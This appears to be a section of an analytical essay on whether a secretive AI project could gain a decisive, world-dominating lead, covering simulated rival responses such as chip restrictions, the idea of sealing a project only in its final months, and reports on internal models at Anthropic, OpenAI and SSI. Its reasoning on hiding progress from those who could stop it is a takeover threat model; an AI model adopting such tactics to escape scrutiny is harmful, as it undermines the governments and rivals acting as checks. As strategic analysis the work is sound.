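A sealed project is the hardest version to finance and sustain. Nobody outside can test its models, so investors or officials would have to pay for years based on its own reports. It would also need AI systems that can do research well enough to replace outside research, which today's systems can't. If it can't add chips, its software can keep improving itself only if the returns to research effort are high enough.

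A closed project would still depend on suppliers. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from a single Dutch company. If governments feared the project, they could cut off its chip supply without knowing any of its secrets. That may be easier than organizing the research coalition Kokotajlo considered, because a few companies and governments control the chips, while ideas spread through thousands of people.

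Sytsma's simulations give a rough idea of when such measures would work. The follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's chips and hardware and slows its research. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a 100-fold income gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of those with it. Acting earlier worked better, so secrecy helps a project most if it hides the period when rivals could still stop it.

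A project could avoid many of these drawbacks by sealing itself only for the last few months. By then it would have collected its data, bought its chips and built reliable AI researchers. By the earlier estimate, it would have only about a 6% chance of missing a big outside idea in three months. But it would have to reopen to use its advantage. World domination involves factories, armies and other people's decisions, and a project can't direct those without taking in information about them.

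### How near today's companies come

Anthropic and OpenAI already have part of what the company scenario requires. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

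According to Mills's sources, the companies are holding these models back because they have had trouble making them safe, not to surprise their rivals. The effect on rivals is still partly the same, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Some people want to make the arrangement permanent, so that the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products for business or science that draw on them.

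Both companies have private models in reserve, so this doesn't mean that either is far ahead of the other. The phrase "far more powerful" also comes from unnamed sources, without test scores.

The private models aren't very secret either. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used an unreleased model on hundreds of mathematics problems. By announcing these results, the companies showed everyone what was possible. A project that wanted to take off unnoticed would have had to keep the proofs secret.

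Keeping models internal also does not remove the danger from the AI itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Either delay would give rivals time to catch up.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closer to a project without customers. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, and superintelligence was its only planned product (Hetzner, 2024). Selling nothing before then would spare it the work of running a business and deny rivals any model to distil. But SSI was not founded as a sealed project, and its researchers can read what everyone else publishes.

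Sutskever has also argued that the field is changing in a way that would favour such a company. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that AI's age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, would give way to an age of research. If new ideas matter more than size, a small team can compete without the income of a large one. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview.

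*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that eight months later, in July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia made a "substantial" investment of undisclosed size in SSI, which still had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion. SSI said that its research had become worth scaling and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. So SSI needs more computing power, just as its competitors do, even if it started with different ideas.

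Investors have evidently been willing to fund a company with nothing to sell, as Kokotajlo expected, but the amounts are small by the leading AI companies' standards. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about two months. Globes also reported in August 2026 that SSI might soon present a model to the public. If SSI sold access to that model, it would gain income and users' data, and rivals could start learning from the model's answers.
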